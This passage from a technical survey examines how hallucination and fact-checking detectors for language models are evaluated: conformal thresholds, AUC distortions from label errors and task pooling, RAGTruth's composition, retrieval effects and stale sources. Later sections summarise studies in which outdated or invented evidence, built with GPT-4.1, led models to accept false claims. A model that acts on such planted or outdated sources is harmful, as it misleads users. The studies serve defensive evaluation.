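*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for several scores at once. The method compares each score for a new answer with the scores in a labelled calibration set, then combines the results. If the set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit with high probability.

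Both methods belong to or resemble conformal prediction, a family of techniques for turning scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. The scores don't have to be probabilities. The main condition is that the labelled examples and the new cases come from the same kind of data.

A guarantee can also apply to recall. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used scores based on the similarity between an answer and its source. To catch about 95% of unsupported answers, it took several hundred answers known to be unsupported and flagged anything scoring above roughly the lowest 5% of them. Recall was close to the target on every dataset, but the false positive rate ranged from very low to very high.

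| Dataset | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, the unsupported answers had an average score of 0.332 and the supported ones 0.302. To catch 95% of the unsupported answers, as guaranteed, the threshold had to drop to 0.060. At that threshold the checker also flagged every supported answer, which made it useless. GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, wrongly flagged only 7% of the supported answers but caught just 67% of the unsupported ones. Sinha estimates that using the similarity scores to catch only 67% would still wrongly flag about 78% of the supported answers, so the false positives were due to the scores rather than the 95% target.

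Other researchers remove doubtful claims from an answer and guarantee that every remaining claim is supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for scores that are higher when a claim is better supported.

1. For each labelled answer, find the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is supported.
2. Sort these thresholds. With n answers and an allowed error rate α, take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
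3. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores at or below that threshold.

If the new answers resemble the labelled ones, at least a fraction 1 − α of the filtered answers will contain no unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues found that this guarantee failed when the data changed or they added distracting text. An empty answer counts as fully supported, so a threshold strict enough to remove every claim can still meet the target.

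*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured this effect on answers that needed several rounds of document search. It tested two models on three datasets with a 95% target. After filtering, 95.8–97.2% of the answers contained no unsupported claims, compared with 55.6–76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4.4–31.1% of the claims, and 9.7–51.4% of the answers had any text left.

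The result is worse for the answers a user would read. In the setup where only 9.7% of answers had any text left, at least 2.8% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim. Since an empty answer can't contain one, at least 29% of the answers with text did.

The small calibration sets explain some of the lost text. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time and set the threshold at the score ranked 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30. That was the highest score, so one unsupported claim with an unusually high score could determine the threshold. With 300 labelled answers, the threshold would be the 286th score, and the exact values of the 14 scores above it wouldn't matter. More labels would make the threshold more stable, but they wouldn't help if the score can't separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

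## How test data and labels change an AUC figure

A checker's AUC also depends on the test data. The AUC can change a lot if some labels are wrong, or if the test answers contain clues that ordinary answers lack.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose a share a of the claims labelled unsupported are really supported, and a share b of the claims labelled supported are really unsupported. If these errors are unrelated to the checker's scores, then:

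measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With a at 15% and b at 5%, a perfect checker would have a measured AUC of 0.90, and a checker with a true AUC of 0.90 would have 0.82. Such errors narrow the gaps between checkers but don't change their order, except by chance. The order changes when the errors fall mostly on claims on which the checkers disagree.

Seo and colleagues saw a ranking change after they corrected labels. They used a language model to help discard vague statements, then took 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They looked for bad labels in three steps.

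1. Four general models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one model contradicted the label in 40% of the examples.
2. Three prompted judges read the explanations. They checked whether each one covered the whole claim, whether its reasoning matched its verdict and whether every step was justified. Explanations for 344 examples passed all three checks.
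3. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 cases where the model was wrong.

An example could be ambiguous because of rounding, such as when the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000. The researchers corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine models again. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims.

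| Model | Before correction | Rank | After correction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck's score rose, but the larger models' scores rose more. The way labels were selected for review probably explains part of the difference. A wrong label could be found only if at least one of four general models disagreed with it. If all four made the same mistake as the annotators, the label stayed, and a checker that judged the claim correctly was still marked wrong. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but other general models may judge claims similarly.

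The ambiguous examples also helped MiniCheck before they were removed. MiniCheck scored 30.9 on them against the original labels, while o1 scored 9.4. The selection partly explains this difference too, because an example could enter this group only if a general model had disputed its label.

People confirmed each of the 117 corrections, so this doesn't make them wrong, but it does weaken the new ranking as evidence that MiniCheck is worse than the models just above it. Two of those models lead it by less than two points. A fairer test would have people recheck a random sample, including examples that no model disputed. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the examples they didn't inspect may contain errors, and they warn against applying their 16% rate of bad or ambiguous labels to the full benchmarks.

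Most of the wrong labels marked supported claims as unsupported, so a checker that correctly passed such a claim appeared to have missed an error. Labels can also miss unsupported claims. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases where a refined set of labels for RAGTruth differs from the original. In 676 of them, the original annotators marked nothing as unsupported, while the refined labels mark at least one passage.

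In one case, the source lists 100 people affected by an illness, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Under the original labels, catching this mistake would have counted as a false alarm.

### Labels made by machines

Labelling by hand is slow, so many researchers use a program instead. A common method compares the AI's answer with a short reference answer and marks it as wrong if the two share too few words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests this method with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and the usual cut-off of 0.3.

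The trouble is easy to see with a reference answer of one word, such as "Paris". If a correct answer has n words and one of them is "Paris", the share of its words that match is 1/n, and the share of the reference that it covers is 1. ROUGE-L is the harmonic mean of the two:

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

When the reference answer is just "Paris", "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and counts as correct, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words is labeled a hallucination, so a detector can get a good AUC just by rating long answers as more likely to be hallucinations.

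*The Illusion of Progress* compares word-overlap labels with verdicts from GPT-4o mini. The detectors it tests estimate the answering model's uncertainty instead of checking a source. One of them, perplexity, is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it wrote. Its AUC on Mistral 7B's answers to a set of real Google queries was 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's labels. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower AUC; relative to the higher AUC, the drop is 31%.

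Word-overlap labels didn't inflate every result. For answers from Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity's average AUC over three datasets was 0.715 with word-overlap labels and 0.725 with labels from GPT-4o mini. Answer length had a clearer effect. In one experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any facts raised a detector's AUC from 0.852 to 0.964.

Answer length also helps predict errors. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the average length of several answers to the same question had an AUC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Eigenscore, a much more complex method that compares the model's internal states across several answers, had 0.747 and 0.694. With RAGTruth's human labels, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone had an AUC of 0.712 on question answering, but about 0.5 on the other two tasks. Longer answers have more room for errors, so it is reasonable for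 a detector to use length, but it should have a higher AUC than length alone.

GPT-4o mini's labels are more accurate than those from word overlap, but they still contain errors. The researchers had people judge 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. Both methods caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. Of the answers GPT-4o mini marked as wrong, 73.6% were actually wrong, compared with 40.1% for word overlap.

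Labels from a language model cause a different problem when the detector is a similar model. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this on TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers based on supplied documents. People labelled every sentence, with up to six votes per sentence. A prompted model then labelled the same answers, and its labels matched the human ones on 74.9% of them.

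| Detector | F1 on human labels | F1 on the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three worked examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The prompted judge used the same instructions as the labelling model, plus the three examples, so the two made many of the same mistakes. Its lead over the fine-tuned model grew from about 3 points to 22. The formula for random label errors doesn't apply here, because these label errors are correlated with the detector's scores and raise its result.

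### Invented errors

Some test sets avoid labelling by telling a model to write wrong answers. HaluEval, for example, pairs correct answers with false ones written by GPT-3.5. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned and tested Mistral 7B on this kind of data and on errors that models had made without being told to. It classified 99.6% of HaluEval answers correctly, but only 87.4% of RAGTruth's question-answering responses and 72.7% of those in TRIVIA+. Deliberate errors apparently have a recognisable style. Their labels can also be wrong, because a model told to write a false answer may write a true one.

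*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in six test sets and compared 22 detection methods. Most of these methods read a language model's internal states instead of checking claims against a source. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about checkers such as MiniCheck, but the flaws in the data could affect any detector.

The control measures only how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on a medical set. A correct answer copied from the reference matches it perfectly, so a high AUC may be almost guaranteed.

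DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu built from changes in hidden states between layers, had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers. When the model wrote its own answers to the same questions, the AUC fell to 0.62. Most of DRIFT's advantage over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, had depended on how HaluEval presents its answers.

### What RAGTruth contains

RAGTruth avoids this problem because its errors are natural. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public test set for document-based answers with human labels detailed enough to evaluate individual tokens. This helps explain why so many papers use it.

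Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, describe its contents. It has 2,965 prompts and an answer to each from six models, which makes 17,790 answers. The prompts cover three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from web passages;
- summarising news articles;
- describing a business from structured data, such as its address, opening hours and reviews (called data-to-text).

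The share of answers with unsupported content varies enormously. The table gives Dubanowska and colleagues' figures for five of the six models.

| Model that wrote the answers | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28% | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86% | 52% | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84% | 32% | 22% |

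A detector that can recognise the task, or the model that wrote the answer, already has a good deal of information about the label. The data-to-text task is trivial to recognise because only its prompts contain JSON, a computer data format. A simple probe on Llama 2 7B's hidden states identified those prompts perfectly.

### How pooling tasks raises an AUC

Researchers often pool all the answers in a test set and calculate one AUC. Suppose a test has 100 data-to-text answers, of which 80 are unsupported, and 100 summaries, of which 20 are unsupported. A useless checker gives every data-to-text answer a score of 0.7 and every summary a score of 0.2. Within each task all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives four kinds of pairs, each with one unsupported and one supported answer.

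| Unsupported answer | Supported answer | Pairs | Pairs won, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | Data-to-text | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 800 |
| Data-to-text | Summary | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Summary | Summary | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | 800 |
| Summary | Data-to-text | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 8,000 / 10,000, or 0.80, although the checker doesn't separate supported answers from unsupported ones in either task. If it scored the summaries higher instead, the pooled AUC would be 0.20.

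MiniCheck's results on RAGTruth fit this pattern. Rathmayr and colleagues measured a pooled AUC of 0.663, which is higher than the AUC for any of the three tasks (0.490 to 0.605).

Dubanowska and colleagues tried the useless checker on real data. They flagged every data-to-text answer from Llama 2 7B and passed everything else. This rule had an AUC of 0.712, close to the 0.7325 previously reported on the same answers for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internal states. When they ran ReDeEP themselves, its pooled AUC was 0.732, but its AUC was only 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text.

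The rule also works on the full test set, which includes answers from all six models. There, 64.3% of data-to-text answers are unsupported, compared with 34.9% of answers overall. Flagging every data-to-text answer, without reading any of them, would catch 61% of the unsupported answers at a false positive rate of 18%. This gives an AUC of about 0.716, higher than MiniCheck's 0.663.

Pooling answers from different models has the same effect. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested a measure of how closely the sentences in an answer resemble the source passages. Unsupported answers scored lower than supported ones when Llama 2 models wrote them, but higher when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Mistral 7B did. Reversing the scores for those last three models raised the pooled AUC from 0.556 to 0.669, and Shen concludes that pooling had hidden a useful signal.

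Shen's other figures suggest a different explanation. The AUC was 0.524 within the Llama group and 0.509 within the other group, so the measure was barely better than chance in either. The higher pooled figure must come from comparing answers across the groups. About 41% of the Llama answers were unsupported, compared with about 17% of the others. Flagging every Llama answer and no others would have given an AUC of about 0.64.

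To fix this, evaluators can calculate an AUC within each task and average the results, or count only pairs from the same task. This lowers the AUC of good detectors less than that of poor ones. Rathmayr and colleagues' largest probe averaged 0.859 across tasks, compared with 0.894 when the tasks were pooled.

### Why AUCs on RAGTruth disagree

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark and report that all 22 of their methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57 on it. Their results table has two exceptions, at 0.39 and 0.78, but most of the methods were close to chance. Other researchers, whose experiments differed in several ways, have reported AUCs above 0.85 on the same dataset.

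| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT | Rathmayr and colleagues' probes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used for training | 400 | 15,090 |
| Answers used for testing | 100 | 2,700 |
| Values describing each answer | 49,164 | 512 |
| AUC | 0.47 | 0.879 to 0.894 |

The small test set makes the low figures imprecise. With about 31 unsupported answers among 100, a detector that guesses at random would usually have an AUC between 0.38 and 0.62. But chance can't explain the whole gap, because a detector with a true AUC of 0.85 would rarely score below 0.76 on a test of that size.

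The lack of training data is a more likely cause. DRIFT had over 100 values for every training answer, which makes it easy to fit patterns that don't recur. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes had the same problem without compression, even with 15,090 answers. But this can't be the only cause either, because DRIFT reached 0.91 on another test set, HaluBench, with equally few examples. HaluBench may be easier, since the word-overlap control had an AUC of 0.77 there.

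Many of the 22 methods need no labelled training data, and the choice of model matters more for them. A method that measures the generating model's uncertainty can't work properly if a different model wrote the answer, and none of the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used is among the six whose answers RAGTruth's annotators labelled. If the 12 newer models wrote their own answers, RAGTruth's labels wouldn't apply to those answers.

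The low results are therefore weak evidence that RAGTruth's errors are undetectable, but the high results came from detectors trained on RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Overall AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. A language model had labelled the SQuAD answers, which may have lowered the figures somewhat.

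### Old answers and reused tests

All six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and the weaker ones made most of the errors. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced only about 88 of the roughly 940 unsupported answers in the test set. An AUC pooled across all six models therefore mostly measures how well a checker finds the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

Errors seem harder to find in answers from better models. LettuceDetect-large had an AUC of 0.885 on answers from Llama 2 13B, but 0.767 on those from GPT-4 and 0.731 on those from GPT-3.5. The GPT figures are rough because those models made few errors, but they suggest that a checker's AUC on RAGTruth overstates its performance on answers from current models.

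Test documents have also become longer. The longest source text is about 2,800 characters in RAGTruth's question-answering set and 94,000 in TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues compared answers based on sources of under 1,000 characters with answers based on sources of more than 5,000. With the longer sources, F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504 for the fine-tuned model and from 0.712 to 0.621 for a prompted judge.

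Some researchers have added newer answers to RAGTruth, but they usually have a model label them instead of human annotators. *LEMON* (2026) adds answers from three newer models and uses Qwen2.5 32B to mark the unsupported passages. A check of its labels found that most mistakes were supported passages marked as unsupported. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes RAGTruth among its 17 datasets, but newer models write the answers and GPT-4o mini labels them. Two AUCs reported "on RAGTruth" may therefore be based on different answers and different labels, with only the prompts in common. FaithBench, by contrast, has human labels for summaries by newer models.

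Testing many checkers on one test set also inflates the best result. Suppose 20 checkers are equally good and their measured AUCs have independent errors, with a standard error of 0.01. The highest of the 20 AUCs will be about 0.019 too high on average. In practice the checkers are tested on the same answers, so the errors in their AUCs are correlated and the effect is smaller.

Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on the RAGTruth test set. To estimate how much choosing the best configuration on the test data had inflated their AUC, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on one half of the test answers and scored it on the other half. The inflation was only 0.002. This estimate doesn't cover the choices that other teams have made on the same 2,700 answers since RAGTruth's release, or the possibility that newer models saw the dataset during training.

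### What to report beside an AUC

The same answers can produce several AUCs, depending on which ones count as positives, so a reader needs to know the definition used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) scores one set of RAGTruth answers under four definitions of an error, such as any marked passage or only passages that conflict with the source. Li and colleagues add that differences in models, prompts and generation settings often make published figures impossible to compare. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing a checking model with simple rules based on features of the data, and testing it on a dataset not used in training or tuning.

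The table applies these points to Rathmayr and colleagues' largest probe. Most of the figures come from their paper, but the figure for the data-to-text rule was calculated from the base rates.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as positive | A whole answer with any unsupported passage |
| Pooled AUC and 95% interval | 0.894 (0.881 to 0.907) |
| AUC for each task | Data-to-text 0.880, question answering 0.858, summaries 0.838 |
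| Test size and base rate | 2,700 answers, 34.9% unsupported |
| Source of the answers | Six models from 2023 |
| Source of the labels | Human annotators |
| Training data | 15,090 answers from the same dataset |
| Simple rules for comparison | Answer length 0.664, flagging all data-to-text answers about 0.716 |
| Choices made using the test answers | How far to compress the hidden states |
| AUC on another dataset | 0.643 to 0.943 on HaluEval, depending on the task and the probe |

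## How verdicts depend on the source

Most of the benchmarks described so far supply the right document with each claim. In ordinary use, a checker often has to find the evidence in a large collection first. Even a flawless judging model can only compare the claim with what the search returns.

### Searching for evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe a typical search.

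1. Cut the documents into passages. For Wikipedia, a passage is two consecutive sentences, which turns 5.4 million pages into 20.8 million passages.
2. Rank the passages by the words they share with the claim.
3. Rank them again by meaning. An embedding model turns the claim and each passage into lists of numbers, and the passages with the most similar numbers come first.
4. Merge the two rankings and keep at most 40 passages.
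5. Have a slower model compare the claim with each of those passages and put them in a new order.
6. Give the judging model up to eight passages from the top.

The merging step adds up a small score from each ranking:

passage score = sum over rankings of 1 / (60 + r)

Here r is 0 for the first passage in a ranking, 1 for the second, and so on. A passage that comes second in both rankings scores 1/61 + 1/61 = 0.0328. One that comes first in one ranking and fourth in the other scores 1/60 + 1/63 = 0.0325, so the more consistent passage ranks slightly higher.

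A search can miss evidence that has little in common with the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example "The founder of Acme was born in France", which depends on three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage mentions neither Acme nor its founder. If the search misses it, the claim looks unsupported even though the source supports it.

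Passages about the wrong group or year cause other errors. For example, a current medical guideline might set the daily dose of a drug at 10 mg for adults and 5 mg for children, while the 2015 edition gave adults 20 mg.

| Claim | Passage the search returns | Likely verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults take 10 mg | A list of side effects | Not mentioned | False alarm |
| Adults take 10 mg | "The dose is 5 mg", from the section on children | Contradicted | False alarm |
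| Adults take 20 mg | "The adult dose is 20 mg", from the 2015 edition | Supported | Missed error |

The judging model reads the passage correctly in all three cases. In the last two, splitting the document into passages removed the heading or date that would have shown that the passage didn't apply.

### Small and large collections

Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same 293 claims against two collections of sources. The small one contained only evidence that human annotators had selected. The full one contained all of Wikipedia for claims from the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 datasets, and archived web pages for claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers had investigated. A Qwen3.5 model with nine billion parameters labeled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or, for AVeriTeC claims, "conflicting evidence".

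| Dataset | Claims | Accuracy, small collection | Accuracy, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 100 | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 93 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 100 | 65.0% | 36.0% |

Missed passages don't explain the loss on Wikipedia. Annotators had found enough evidence to decide 128 of the Wikipedia claims. The judging model received all of that evidence for 127 claims with the small collection and 109 with the full one, but it judged 101 correctly in both cases. Other passages may have contained the same facts, or the model may have learned the answers in training.

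The loss came from the other 65 Wikipedia claims, which the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The model got 49 of them right with the small collection and only 14 with the full one. For 39 of these claims, the small collection contained nothing on the subject, so the right verdict was easy. The full collection supplied related passages, and the model called 48 of the 65 claims supported or refuted.

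A source checker that flags both "refuted" and "not enough information" would do somewhat better, because it would miss only the claims wrongly judged "supported". Some of the "supported" verdicts counted as wrong may be right, since the researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia contained evidence the annotators had missed.

The AVeriTeC result is weaker evidence about the effect of collection size because the two collections also differed in content. The small collection held short answers written by annotators, while the full one held raw web text. Of the 99 claims that cited a web page, only 39 had all their cited pages in the full collection.

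Letting the model search repeatedly didn't solve the problem. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches got 54.2% right, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent averaged 8.8 model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search, and supplied complete evidence for fewer claims. A simpler method, which searched again only if the model judged the evidence insufficient, gained one to four points in one run but used more than twice as many calls.

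### OpenAI's guardrail benchmark

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a checker that searches a developer's own files and reports how the checker's AUC changed as the collection grew. The page is undated but was online by February 2026, and newer models have since superseded the four it covers.

The test has 300 statements. Half are contradicted by the documents or completely unsupported, and the rest are either supported or contain nothing to check. The main 3 MB collection has 15 company filings to the US financial regulator, five each from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford. OpenAI also tested a 1 MB collection with one filing from each company, and two larger ones that also included other financial documents.

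| Model | 1 MB | 3 MB | 11 MB | 105 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| gpt-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |

OpenAI's explanation is that a larger collection has more irrelevant documents, and that the search finds passages that are similar in meaning to a statement but may have no bearing on whether it is true. This fits the results for three of the models, but gpt-5 showed no steady trend and did best with the largest collection.

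Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each of these AUCs a standard error of about 0.014 to 0.025. The fall of 0.112 for gpt-4.1-mini is too large to be chance, but the fall of 0.030 for gpt-5-mini could be. The 1 MB figures are harder to interpret, because that collection lacks 12 of the 15 filings and OpenAI doesn't say whether it relabelled the statements that depended on them. The AUC for gpt-4.1-mini still fell by 0.074 between 3 MB and 105 MB, where every collection has all 15 filings.

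At 80% recall, gpt-4.1-mini's precision fell from 85% with the smallest collection to 72% with the largest. Those figures assume that half of all statements are unsupported. If only 8% were, precision would fall from about 33% to about 18% at the same error rates.

Size also affected speed. The median time per check rose from 19 to 37 seconds for gpt-5-mini but stayed near seven seconds for gpt-4.1-mini. Developers should also watch for failed checks, because the guardrail reports the text as not flagged if the program can't read the model's output.

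### When the source is wrong

Even a perfect checker passes a false claim if its source supports it, as with the misprinted library leaflet. Many such sources were once right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official sources had reversed their position. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

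The researchers asked models about these cases, first without a document and then with an outdated one, and counted how often the document turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without an instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's. With an instruction to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to 83 medical questions without a document, but no longer gave it on 74 of them after seeing the outdated one. When the document was up to date, the open models tested followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

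These experiments tested models that answer questions, not checkers, but a checker that reads the same outdated document will pass the wrong answer.

Benchmarks can also contain outdated evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) compared AVeriTeC's evidence with newer search results and found 57 cases in which the dates didn't match. A checker with current evidence could give the right verdict on such a claim and still be marked wrong.

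A false source can lead a model to believe a false claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 4,800 false claims based on real news stories, along with invented evidence that it revised over several rounds. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence they examined to be credible. Seven models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), and the invented evidence raised the average rating by 93%. GPT-5's rating of the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 with this evidence, but was 1.72 with evidence produced by an earlier method.

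Wan and colleagues asked the models whether the claims were credible, so accepting them was a mistake. A source checker, however, should pass every claim that the invented evidence supports. The researchers also gave the evidence to the models directly, so their results don't measure how often a search would return an invented or planted page.

### When the judging model relies on memory

A judging model can also ignore a source that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took models that grade answers against a reference answer and replaced the right reference with a wrong one. For example, if the reference for the capital of France were "Lyon", a model following its instructions would mark "Lyon" correct and "Paris" incorrect.

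The next table gives accuracy on science questions, with the replacements drawn at random from answers of the same type.

| Judging model | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Half of the answers matched the wrong reference and half matched the original one. A model that rejected every answer would therefore score 50%, and one that graded entirely from memory would score 0%. Llama's 36.2% means it accepted some answers because they were true, even though they contradicted the reference.

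The models scored lower because the wrong references conflicted with their memory, not because they had trouble with the task. When the wrong references matched a model's own mistaken beliefs, the loss nearly disappeared. More plausible replacements also reduced the loss, raising GPT-4o's score from 49.8% to 77.1%. A stricter instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss with random replacements from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

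A bare answer such as "Lyon" does little to override what a model learned in training, whereas a checker usually gets a passage that explains the fact. Models trained for checking seem to handle such passages well, even when they contradict common knowledge. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) reports that the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck had an AUC of 0.981 when the document agreed with common knowledge and 0.954 when the two conflicted. The AUC of a probe trained to judge claims against the model's own knowledge fell further, from 0.974 to 0.851.

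The opposite test removes the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models label a claim and cite the sentences they based the label on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A model that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information". The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept on FEVER, so lower is better.

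| Judging model | Accuracy with full text | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on texts with the evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

A model may keep its verdict because of memory, or because other sentences still support it after one is deleted. The ordinary fine-tuning data also contained no claims labelled "not enough information", so the model trained on it may have learned never to give that verdict. In either case, that model rarely detects missing evidence, which its 96.2% accuracy doesn't show.

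Training on texts with the evidence removed fixed this, but its effect on accuracy varied by subject. On claims about climate change, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On the scientific and COVID-19 claims tested, the two methods' accuracy was within about a point.

Models can make the same mistake when evidence is incomplete as when it is missing. *InteGround* (2025) found that general language models tended to fill gaps in the evidence from memory and call a claim supported, while entailment models were stricter. Adding an entailment model's verdict to the prompt made the language models more cautious but lowered their overall performance.

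A model's memory can be useful if the model reports it separately. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models on altered passages. In a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's figure but added the figure it remembered and a note that the source looked wrong. Models below seven billion parameters never did this. A checker could use such a note to warn about the source without changing its verdict on whether the source supports the claim.

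### Choosing better sources

Checking several sources helps if their errors are independent. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three copied the same report, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking the other two adds work without improving accuracy.

Language models are poor at telling these situations apart. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) gave models conflicting reports from several cybersecurity tools, some of them corrupted. When the models accepted a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. A statistical method that estimates each tool's reliability failed similarly when two tools were persistently wrong in the same way, rating the corrupted side as almost certainly reliable.

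Ranking sources by credibility avoids a simple head count. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for evidence on 3,180 claims and found 611 for which GPT-4 judged that some pages supported the claim and others refuted it. They tried removing low-credibility sources, giving the model background notes on each publisher, and adding credibility to the ranking:

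ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

The weight β sets how far a trusted but less relevant source can move up. Ge and colleagues report that using credibility well significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy can mislead here, though, because 236 of the 287 claims on which people confirmed a conflict were false, so always answering "false" would be right 82% of the time.

Someone also has to rate the sources. Ge and colleagues took their ratings from a website that rates news outlets and had a language model describe the publishers the site didn't cover. Their own annotators often overestimated the credibility of news sources, rating 95.8% of mainstream outlets credible or neutral, so a filter based on such ratings would remove very little.

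Dates help only if the model can infer from them whether a document still applies. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This requires someone to record when each document expires.

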